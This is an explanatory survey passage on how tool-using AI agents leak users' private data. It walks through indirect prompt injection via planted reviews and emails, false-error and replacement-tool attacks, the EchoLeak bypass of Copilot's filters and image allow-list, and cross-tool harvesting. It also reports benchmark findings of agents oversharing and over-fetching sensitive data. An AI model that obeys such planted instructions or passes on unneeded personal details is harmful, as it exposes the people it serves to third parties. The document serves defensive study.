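Speculation didn't save much time in these experiments. With a single search tool, it cut the median time per task from 8.39 to 7.94 seconds. Rewriting kept most of that gain, with a median of 8.04 seconds. With local substitutes the median was 8.45 seconds, slightly longer than without speculation. On tasks with at least three early calls in parallel, speculation saved 12.3%, or about 0.6 seconds, compared with 11.3% with rewriting and 9.6% with local substitutes.

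Another guard holds back any early call that the model rates as less than 70% likely to be used. The agents abandoned 82% to 89% of their early calls, and the model's average confidence was below 40%, so this guard stops most speculation. In one replay, it reduced provider calls from about eight per task to one. Yet it saved 12.9% in the parallel test, which is hard to explain if the saving comes from sending calls early. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the timings as a ranking of policies, not as estimates for real products.

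None of the guards measurably reduced task success. A language model judged the agents' answers on 30 tasks, each run three times, and all twelve policies scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Rewriting and local substitutes each scored 0.79, speculation without a guard 0.78, and no speculation 0.83. These differences are within the margin of error. But the tools were simulated, so the test is weak evidence that a more generic search would find what a real tenant needs.

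For sensitive questions, the simplest option is to leave speculative calls off. The tenant would wait perhaps half a second longer, and the search company would receive only the search needed for the answer.

Coding agents can avoid this trade-off more easily. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) run guessed steps in a sandbox that blocks network messages, and never guess calls whose effects they can't trace. Their agents still worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, because coding agents spend much of their waiting time on compilers and tests that can run in the sandbox. An agent that mostly waits for other companies' servers can gain much less from this approach.

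## Results that lead the agent to disclose more

A filter can check a call before it leaves, but the agent may have written that call because of something an earlier tool returned.

Suppose a user asks an agent whether their prescription is ready. The agent sends the user's name, Maria Lopez, to a pharmacy's tool. The tool returns an error stating that more than one customer matches and requesting a date of birth. The agent finds the date in the user's stored profile and repeats the call with it.

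### Who wants the date of birth?

If the pharmacy has two customers called Maria Lopez, it needs the date of birth to find the right prescription, and the second call isn't a leak under the minimum-necessary rule. If it has only one, and the provider returns the error because a date of birth makes it easier to match customers with data bought elsewhere, the second call is an induced disclosure. The error can be worded identically in both cases, and the agent can't see the customer database to check which one applies.

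A tool that works as intended can also return text written by an outsider. If the agent looks up the pharmacy in an online directory, the result may include a customer review in which an attacker tells AI assistants to send the user's date of birth to an unrelated address. Researchers call this *indirect prompt injection* because the attacker reaches the model through material it reads for the user.

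The reviewer's request is easier to spot because it names a recipient with no part in the task. The pharmacy is the right recipient, and its question is normal. A request for a date of birth would stand out in a weather tool's results, so a malicious provider does better with a tool where the question sounds routine. The schema doesn't show whether the pharmacy is malicious either, since an honest and a malicious pharmacy could both list date of birth as an optional field from the start.

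A reviewer could test the tool with an invented customer. An honest pharmacy should find no match, while a provider that collects dates of birth might ask for one anyway. However, some honest pharmacies ask everyone for a date of birth to confirm their identity, and a dishonest one could ask only some of its customers. The agent can also pass the request to the user, who probably knows whether pharmacies ask for a date of birth but not how many customers share their name.

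### Orders, errors and replacement tools

Older models usually followed instructions planted in tool results. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with planted instructions to hand over user data, and the attacks succeeded 78% to 99% of the time. They worked on GPT-4o 86% of the time, yet its task completion rate dropped only from 75.5% to 73.1%, so most users would have noticed nothing.

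*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of attack on ten models, using working MCP tools. In one, the tool's result is disguised as a message from the user. In another, the tool returns a false error that requires the agent to follow an extra instruction before it gets an answer. A third hides the instruction in a document that a harmless tool retrieves.

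The benchmark also includes tools with an unnecessary input field. A result can steer the agent towards such a tool by reporting that this tool has replaced the first one. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | False user message | False error | Planted document | Extra field | Replacement tool with extra field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 30.0% | 98.8% | 75.0% |
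| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 42.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.9% | 65.9% | 40.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.6% | 85.3% | 75.0% | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Average of all ten | 45.7% | 39.2% | 20.0% | 76.5% | 53.8% |

GPT-5 ignored nearly every false error but filled in nearly every extra field. It was apparently much better at resisting instructions than at recognizing when a tool didn't need a value.

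These rates don't show how often an agent would disclose a date of birth. In the paper's examples, the planted instructions are to stop a running program, and the extra field asks for the language model's name, which is not very sensitive. The false errors are also cruder than the pharmacy's, because they contain explicit orders to obey. A request for one plausible field might well succeed against GPT-5 more than 1.3% of the time.

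*The Framing Gap* (2026) gives some support for this. GPT-4o leaked nothing in response to ten kinds of plainly worded or disguised attack, but leaked 40% of the time when the same sort of request looked like a routine data-handling step. Two of the wordings worked in all 20 trials. One of those two never worked on GPT-4o-mini, so a test with a few fixed phrases can easily miss a model's weak point. GPT-4o also scored 86% in one study and zero in part of another, so a single rate means little without the wording used to obtain it.

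GPT-5 has a similar weakness, according to the benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026). The model often treats instructions in files and tool results as required by the task, and carries them out alongside the user's request. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Across all the models tested, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and an automatic check counted 15.4%. No model refused more than 1% of the time. A model can also resist by ignoring the instruction, but then the user may never learn of the attack.

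### Several small requests

A pharmacy tool that asked for a name, date of birth, postcode and sex all at once might make the agent or the user hesitate. The tool could instead ask for only the name, then respond to each call with an error that gives a reason for needing one more fact. It could request the date of birth to distinguish patients with the same name, the postcode to find the nearest branch, and the sex to match the insurance record.

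Date of birth, postcode and sex together can identify someone without a name. Eighty years contain about 29,000 possible dates of birth, so in a postcode area with 20,000 residents, a person shares their date of birth with fewer than one other resident on average. Knowing the person's sex halves that number.

The provider can also adapt each result to what the agent has just sent, whereas a tool description is written in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a server's replies contained cues for gathering further information, although the researchers had first trained the agents to leak.

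As with the research agent's web searches, a filter would have to assess each new value together with everything the provider already has. Even then, an honest pharmacy might need all four facts.

### MCP-UPD: an outsider uses the user's own tools

The small steps can also be spread across several trusted tools. *Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this attack MCP Unintended Privacy Disclosure, or MCP-UPD. The attacker doesn't run a tool, and doesn't need to know who the victim is or which tools they use. In the paper's main example, a user asks for recent social media posts on a subject, and one of the posts contains instructions for AI assistants.

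| Phase | What the agent does | In the example | Tools that can do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Reads the planted text | Fetches the posts | 487 |
| Collection | Reads private data | Opens a settings file that contains API keys | 406 |
| Disclosure | Sends the data out | Emails the file's contents to the attacker | 190 |

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools. They had a language model classify the tools from their descriptions, then tried the relevant ones in a real application and checked the results by hand. Of the tools, 8.7% could serve in at least one phase, and 27.2% of the servers had such a tool. Only two servers covered all three phases.

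Most of the tools the paper calls exploitable are working as intended. An email tool, for example, has to send text to other people. The survey measures how common the individual capabilities are, and users combine them when they connect several servers to one agent. It may undercount these capabilities, because about 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to obtain.

To test whether such combinations work, the researchers built ten chains of three popular tools each and tried each chain ten times in the coding application Cursor. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only three did so in six or more attempts. The chain that never worked combined tools for web pages, work plans and music collections. The researchers think it failed because nothing naturally led the model from one tool to the next.

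The choice of model mattered more than the choice of application. The researchers tested one chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, with three wordings and up to three applications. DeepSeek-R1 leaked in 25 of 30 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 35 of 45, and GPT-4.1 in 1 of 45. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never leaked. GPT-5's result seems inconsistent with its 30% score on planted documents in the MCP Security Bench, but the two tests used different wordings and both were small (judging by its scores, the benchmark ran about 20 trials per model).

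### EchoLeak: data that leaves in an image

Data can also reach an outsider without a tool call. A link's address can contain the data, which the website receives when the user opens the link. An image's address can also contain data, but the browser loads the image as soon as the agent's answer appears. A filter that checks only tool arguments would miss both.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at the security company Aim used an image to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions for Copilot to take the most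 sensitive information in its context and put it into an image's address.

Microsoft had several guards in place, and the researchers got past each of them.

| Guard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A filter for prompt injections | The email addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of links and images from outside sites | It didn't recognise every format for writing them |
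| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, so EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product but is not known to have been used to steal data. Aim sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's own rating supports the
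finding.

### How well current models resist

The best models of late 2026 rarely follow planted instructions that other models have followed. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents, made a benchmark from about 1,800 successful attacks. These attacks attempt data theft as well as deletion, unauthorised payments and other harm. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September.

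| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks, and Astra had its safeguards on while the Claude models ran without their specific protections against prompt injection. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the scenarios that tested tool use rather than coding or operating a screen.

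Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker adapts. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded. All of the successes came after a cybersecurity filter had handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Users' requests are handed over in the same way, so users are exposed to the weaker model too. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker could seldom do.

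Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which user is affected. A single attempt from Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks worked on Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time. If that rate held for an email sent to 1,000 people whose agents read their inboxes, the attacker could expect about one success.

OpenAI's workplace tests are closer to the pharmacy's error, because the danger comes from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused data exfiltration in 4.3% of relevant cases. A policy on when to get the user's approval did not lower this rate (4.5%), although the same policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary office work.

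### Is it enough to remove one of three conditions?

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once. These conditions closely match the three phases of MCP-UPD.

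In principle, removing any one of these three conditions stops this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the model, and without a way to send data out the attacker can't receive it. Third-party tools make each condition hard to remove completely.

An agent has private data as soon as the user types something personal. In the weather example, an agent with no access to files or email still had the cancer centre's address. Removing access to the inbox greatly reduces what an attacker can get but doesn't eliminate it.

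Untrusted content includes anything a third-party tool returns, not just web pages and emails from strangers. Even tools from companies the user trusts can return it, as when the directory in the pharmacy example, though honestly run, returned a stranger's review. Without any untrusted content, the agent could still choose to overshare, as it did with the weather company.

Willison lists 17 AI products or features in which researchers had found such attacks between April 2023 and June 2025, and writes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the routes by which data could leave. EchoLeak shows how easily a vendor can overlook such a route. Vendors also can't block every route in an agent that calls third-party tools, because each call sends its arguments to a provider.

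A malicious tool meets two of the three conditions for a leak by itself, because it returns untrusted results and receives the next call's arguments. The only condition left to remove is the agent's access to private data. If an agent must use tools from unknown providers, the most useful step is therefore to keep unrelated private data out of its context, for instance by running it in a separate session without access to the inbox.

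### Guards on what comes back

The easiest guard is to mark each result as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Willison doubts that this can be reliable, because the marks and the planted text reach the model as one sequence. Reco, a security company, reports that Claude Fable followed a note in a customer record directing it to look up a different company's deal, even though its system prompt told it to treat the contents of customer records as passive data. This is one example from a company with a product to sell, and it doesn't show how often marking works. Marking takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

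A filter can inspect results for instructions before the model reads them. Anthropic's filter reduced the adaptive attacker's success against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Willison objects to filters because, even if a product stops 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying until one of the other 5% works.

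Filters can also stop useful work. Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a classifier that flags risky interactions with tools. It lowered the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks that agents completed under attack also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. For GPT-5, attack success fell by only about 4 percentage points, while task completion fell by 14. When the classifier blocked an unnecessary field, the call sometimes failed because the argument was missing. They suggest cleaning the value instead of blocking the call.

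Restricting links and images is more dependable, because a program can enforce it whatever the model has read. The application can refuse to load outside images and can show a link's full address before opening it. If it uses a list of approved sites, the list should exclude any site that forwards requests elsewhere, which Microsoft's list failed to do. These rules address leaks through links and images shown on screen, but not through tool calls. Designs such as CaMeL, which limit what an agent may do with untrusted data, aim to cover tool calls as well.

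The host can also pass on only the parts of a result that it expects. A forecast needs a temperature, a chance of rain and a time, so a small program could copy those values and discard everything else. A field that accepts only a number can't hold an instruction. Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar cleaning of external data, though they didn't test it. The method is much less useful for emails, reviews and web pages, where the user asked for the text itself.

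The host could limit error messages to a short list of codes, such as "wrong date format" or "missing field", and write its own explanation for the model. This approach suits error messages better than most text. A weather tool's request for a date of birth would then fail, because the tool's schema has no such field. The pharmacy's request would still go through, and the host would have to ask Maria Lopez.

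## Results combined and passed on to other tools

Once the pharmacy's tool has confirmed that Maria Lopez's prescription is ready, she might ask the agent to send a courier to collect it. The courier needs her name and the pharmacy's address. If the pharmacy's result also named the medicine, insulin, the agent can copy "insulin" from its context into the courier's notes field. The agent can also infer that she has diabetes and ask the courier to keep a diabetic patient's medicine cool, although the pharmacy never mentioned diabetes. Either way, the courier company learns about her health from a tool it has no connection with.

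One tool's results can reach another because an agent's tools usually share one context. On a computer, the operating system keeps each program's data separate from that of other programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in the agents it studied, where each tool's results stayed in the context for all later calls.

### Tools that place themselves next to others

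A malicious provider can exploit the shared context by getting the agent to call its tool alongside a popular one. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, calls this cross-tool harvesting. The malicious tool's description offers a service that seems to complement the popular tool, such as preparing its input or checking its output. When a task needs the popular tool, the agent tends to call the malicious one just before or after it.

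In one example, the popular tool finds the airport nearest to a given place. The malicious tool is described as checking whether that place matches the user's current location, and it takes the user's address as input. If the address is in the agent's context, the agent supplies it. Similarly, a malicious tool that runs after another tool can collect the first tool's results if it is described as checking them. It can also alter the results before passing them on, for example by raising a share price by 10%.

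To test how many real tools an attacker could target this way, the researchers had GPT-4o write matching malicious tools for 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular agent frameworks. They then gave agents tasks that called for the real tools. For 50 of the 66 tools (76%), the agent called the malicious tool in the intended position in at least one of five attempts. For 48 (73%), it also handed over data. Harvesting worked against 45 tools when the malicious tool ran first and against 31 when it ran second. The data at risk included medical searches, home addresses and document contents.

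Li and colleagues call these 50 tools vulnerable, but the tools' developers can do little about it because the weakness is in how the agent chooses tools. The researchers picked the full set of 66 from 281 they had collected, keeping those they could set up easily and without paying, so it wasn't a random sample. The attack also assumes that the malicious tool is already among the agent's tools.

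The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Two weaker models called the malicious tool less often, apparently because they understood less well how the tools fitted together. Nobody has run this test on the newest models. Some of them are very good at resisting poisoned descriptions, but the descriptions in this attack contain no strange instruction to resist, and the tool may do what its description says.

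A filter on the arguments, based on AirGapAgent, didn't help either. Harvesting from the first position succeeded 54.9% of the time with the filter and 49.4% without it. From the second position, it succeeded 43.8% of the time with the filter and 45.8% without it. Such a filter has to use a tool's stated purpose to judge what the tool needs, and the attacker wrote that purpose.

### Copying without an attacker

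Agents also pass data from one tool to another even when nobody has tried to obtain it. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The tool that reads the transaction returns the whole record, including the card number and security code, and the agent emails all of it to the auditor.

The researchers tested five agent products on prompts that required reading data with one tool and sending some of it to a third party with another. The agents sent unneeded data at least once on 759 of 2,337 such routes (32.5%), and 79.6% of the fields they sent in those runs were unneeded. All five products ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, yet the share of runs with a leak ranged from 11.7% for Claude Code to 33.6% for Codex. So the software around the model makes a large difference to how often agents leak data,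 perhaps because some products pass on more of an earlier result than others.

Guo and colleagues found a similar difference with a newer model. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was about 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw, another agent product, than in Claude Code. Across all the agents they tested, private information was most likely to leak if it came from a calendar.

### Conclusions that no single result supports

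A filter that searches for copied values could catch the card number in the auditor's email, but it would have more trouble with a conclusion drawn from the results but stated in none of them. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOP-Bench, a benchmark of such cases. Each case must meet three conditions, which the paper illustrates with an agent preparing a weekly expense report.

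| Condition | In the expense report |
|---|---|
| The conclusion is sensitive | The user may be looking for a job with a competitor |
| No single result supports it | The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar a lunch, the contacts list a recruiter at the competitor, and the search history a query about non-compete clauses |
| At least two results together support it | The user had lunch with the recruiter and wondered whether their contract allowed a move |

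The agent puts this conclusion in the report, which goes to the user's manager. The manager only needed the expenses.

TOP-Bench has 1,000 synthetic cases. In each one, the model gets a request and the descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, receives prepared results and writes an answer. The request never asks for the sensitive conclusion, and the model can complete the task without stating it. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average but disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%.

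The benchmark combines these two figures into an *H-score*, the harmonic mean of the completion rate and the share of cases without a leak. That share is 100 − 88.6 = 11.4, so the score is

H = 2 × 98.0 × 11.4 / (98.0 + 11.4) = 20.4

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An ordinary average would give 54.7, which would make a model that nearly always leaks look mediocre instead of bad.

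GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B were asked to check whether an anonymised record matched an identity-verification file. GPT-5.4 confirmed that they matched. Qwen3-32B used the same two results but also leaked information nobody had asked for, explaining that a marker in the record referred to custody and a court outcome.

Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five, even though five clues are harder to put together than two. Each result also contained something the task required, so the model had to read and use all of them, and it probably had more to explain in its answer. Every case contains a sensitive conclusion by design, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary requests leak information.

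The benchmark also measures only the model's final response, and Qiao and colleagues did not examine what went into tool calls. A provider learns the conclusion only if the agent sends that response to the provider's tool. If the user reads the expense report on their own screen and deletes the remark about the recruiter, no provider receives the remark, but if the agent submits the report with the remark through an expenses service, both the service and the manager receive it.

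### Prompts compared with training

The researchers tried three privacy prompts and a training method called TOP-Align, which first trains a model on examples of safe and useful answers, then on pairs of answers so that it learns to prefer the safe one. They compared the prompts with TOP-Align on Qwen3-32B, using 500 new cases.

| Protection | Tasks completed | Cases with a leak | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
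| None | 98.8% | 78.4% | 35.5 |
| Best privacy prompt | 97.8% | 74.0% | 41.1 |
| TOP-Align | 97.4% | 64.8% | 51.7 |

Training clearly did better than prompting, though the trained model still leaked in nearly two thirds of cases. The comparison may exaggerate training's advantage, because the model answered without reasoning first, and prompts work better on models that reason. In a separate test on TOP-Bench, four models with reasoning on leaked in 81.4% of cases without a privacy prompt and 69.8% with the best one, although they completed fewer tasks with it. Nobody has tested TOP-Align with reasoning on, or on a second model.

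### Agents that fetch more than they need

An agent can only combine or copy what it has already fetched, and it often fetches more than it needs. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,182 synthetic tasks, each of which the agent could complete without accessing certain private data. In one healthcare task, the agent needed two laboratory values and could request either those two fields or the patient's entire record, which also held a national identity number and a home address.

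Of the ten models, Llama-3.2-3B fetched data outside the task's scope least often, in 6.77% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so most often, in 51.95%. Models that completed more tasks generally fetched more unneeded data, but GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate and fetched unneeded data in only 20.56% of cases. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so current rates may be quite different.

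Tools can also return too much when the agent's request is reasonable. In *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026), a fictional user named Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The assistant checks her calendar and email, which return the details it needs but also fertility appointments and messages about IVF.

The researchers tested seven models on 62 such scenarios. Depending on the model, the final output leaked private information in 24% to 40% of scenarios, but private information went somewhere inappropriate at some stage in 82% to 94%. According to the paper's summary, most violations occurred when tools returned their results. The detailed discussion puts equal emphasis on Emma's own instructions, which often contained more information than the agent needed.

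### Has a fetched fact leaked?

Suppose the assistant reads about Emma's fertility appointment but tells her manager only that she is sick. If a leak means sending a value to a tool that doesn't need it, nothing has leaked, because the calendar company already had the appointment and the manager and the other providers still don't know about it. Similarly, a human secretary who saw the entry while checking Emma's diary wouldn't have betrayed her confidence.

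Zhang and colleagues are stricter and treat the unnecessary fetch itself as a privacy leak. Ngong and colleagues likewise count it as a violation of contextual integrity, because the information has moved from the calendar to the agent. Their case is strongest when the move adds a new recipient, such as another company whose servers run the model. Emma presumably accepted that this company would see some of her calendar, but she may not have expected it to read about her treatment when she only wanted to call in sick.

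Still, it seems better to call this *exposure* and count it separately. A rate is hard to interpret if it counts a fact read by Emma's own assistant the same way as a fact sent to her manager, and the two need different remedies.

Exposure matters mainly because it makes a later leak easier. *PrivacyPeek* followed each task with a question designed to draw out the private fact. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched unneeded data and then revealed a protected fact in 45.6% of all cases. It fetched such data without revealing a protected fact, either in its original answer or under questioning, in only 4.5%. These questions were a stress test, but a malicious tool called later in the same conversation could prompt the model with a similar question.

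### Fetching less

Telling the agent to fetch less helps only partly. A privacy instruction cut GPT-5.1's rate of unnecessary fetching from 20.56% to 11.77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.22% to 36.47%. Marking data as confidential was even less reliable. When the data was marked, five of the ten models were more likely to reveal a protected fact under questioning, perhaps because the marker drew attention to it.

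Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent can fetch, for example with tools that return only approved fields. This is more dependable than an instruction because the rest of the record never enters the context. However, someone must decide in advance which fields a task needs, and a general assistant gets tasks that nobody has planned for.

In the expense-report example, the agent has no obvious need for the user's search history. Without that history, a lunch with a recruiter could look like an ordinary business meeting. In the insulin example, fetching less data would not have helped if the courier had to keep the insulin cold.

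### Separate contexts for separate tools

A developer can also divide the context instead of limiting what enters it. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own copy of the language model and its own memory. A central program, the hub, receives the user's requests, passes messages between apps, and asks the user's permission before sharing data.

In one test, a user booked a doctor's appointment, mentioning recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma, and then asked for a flight to Paris. An ordinary agent with a shared context included the medical details in the flight booking. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission to share personal information. When the user refused, the travel app received none of it, not even the user's name and email address, so the user had to enter those again.

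Separation didn't reduce the system's accuracy on standard tests, and it added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of requests. Its effect on security is harder to judge. Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the ordinary agent. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, always with a warning, and the outcome then depended on the user. In practice, users approve almost all permission requests, at least in coding agents.

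Cross-tool harvesting can get around this design. Li and colleagues gave IsolateGPT a malicious tool that offered to add tax and tips to a taxi fare. The hub chooses tools from their descriptions, and in all ten runs it planned to call the malicious tool right after the real taxi tool. The user would then have to refuse a request that looks sensible.

Some tasks need information from several tools at once. To write an expense report, for example, a model needs both the bank statement and the calendar. If the calendar lists a lunch with a recruiter, separate contexts can keep that entry from the bank's tool, but not from the model that writes the report.

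### Checking what the calls add up to

If the agent states the conclusion outright, a filter can look for it in the outgoing text. The filter would have to determine whether an expense report needs a remark about job hunting, which is fairly easy. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against written rules, found that judging a single call was easier than catching actions that look fine individually but are unsafe together.

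A guard can catch some of these combinations by keeping track of earlier steps. In 22 of 60 experimental runs in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent took permitted steps that together went beyond the user's consent. A guard that considered the steps together stopped all of these violations, while one that checked only whether the actions fitted the user's request made no measurable difference.

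Other combinations cause leaks that cannot be detected from a single run. The same paper describes an assistant that schedules a meeting and may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday and has an appointment on Monday. The assistant offers Tuesday if the appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if it is a confidential job interview. The user is free on both days and the assistant may say so, but its choice of day depends on the reason for the Monday appointment, which it may not share.

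Pandey and colleagues turn this into a rule that two runs with the same request and the same free slots must disclose the same thing. A single run can't break the rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, however capable it is, must therefore let every run through, including both runs in a pair that breaks the rule. Nine language models approved nearly all actions when they checked them one at a time, but noticed the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six guard systems that the researchers surveyed compares runs.

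A developer could make the comparison by running the assistant repeatedly on test calendars that differ only in the reason for the appointment. A few runs wouldn't prove much, because the assistant might pick different days by chance. An easier solution for a scheduling assistant is to have the calendar tool return only free and busy times. The assistant's offers then can't depend on the reason for the appointment, unless it can find that reason elsewhere, such as in an email.

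## Tracking data flows and setting permissions

Limiting a calendar tool to free and busy times works because ordinary code, not the model, decides what data gets through. *Information-flow control*, a method from the 1970s, extends this idea to all the data an agent handles. Software outside the model labels each piece of data and checks the labels before a tool call is sent.

### Labels that travel with the data

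Each piece of data has a *confidentiality* label, which lists who may read it, and an *integrity* label, which marks its source as trusted or untrusted. Suppose Maria Lopez asks her agent to find advice on travelling with insulin and email it and her current dose to her doctor, Dr Chen. The agent reads her medical record and a web page, then writes the email.

| Data | Source | Permitted readers |
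|---|---|---|
| Medical record | Trusted | Maria, Dr Chen |
| Web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Email based on both | Untrusted | Maria, Dr Chen |

The email inherits the stricter label of each kind. If z is computed from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if both x and y are.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents two rules for checking tool calls. The confidentiality rule allows a call only if every recipient is permitted to read the data. The trusted-action rule allows a call with real consequences only if nothing untrusted has influenced it.

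The email to Dr Chen passes the confidentiality rule. If the web page contained a planted instruction to send the record to a stranger and the model followed it, the software would still block the email. The rule also covers conclusions the model draws from labelled data. For example, a note asking a courier to keep a diabetic patient's medicine cool inherits the label of the pharmacy result it came from, even though that result never contained the word "diabetic".

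But the email to Dr Chen fails the trusted-action rule, because the web page influenced it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a call that sends data out if it satisfies either rule. Maria can then also send her record to her sister, who isn't a permitted reader, as long as the agent hasn't read anything untrusted, because the call is assumed to be what Maria intended.

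That assumption is reasonable when the danger is a planted instruction, but much less so when the danger is oversharing. Agents often include private details that nobody asked them to send, and the either-or version allows this whenever the context is trusted. To prevent oversharing, the confidentiality rule has to apply to every call, and the user has to approve any exceptions.

### CaMeL and FIDES

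Labels soon become too strict if one model reads everything. Once the agent has read the web page, all its later output counts as untrusted, and once it has read the record, only Maria and Dr Chen may receive that output. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, address this with two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work without seeing untrusted text. The other, *quarantined* model reads that text but can't call tools.

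In CaMeL, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Maria, the program would fetch the dose and the web page, have the quarantined model summarise the page, and email both to Dr Chen. An interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers and checks the tags at every call. A planted instruction could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add another email to the program.

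FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. It can also open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted and restricts later calls. As a compromise, it can ask the quarantined model a question about the data and limit the answer to yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction.

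According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL therefore works poorly for requests such as "do the tasks listed in this email", because the planning model has to write the program before anyone has read the list. FIDES can open the email and continue, though it may then need approval for each task.

*RTBAS* (2025) uses a language model and an analysis of the main model's attention to judge which earlier data a call needs. The software hides the rest, so the call inherits only the remaining data's labels. If the judgement is wrong, the agent may lack data it needs, but it can't leak the hidden data.

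### The cost in completed tasks

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and attacks planted in the data that tools return. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

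| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, one model | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of the failures are intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a planted instruction works. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making wrong or unnecessary tool calls. A better model helps with these, and with o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

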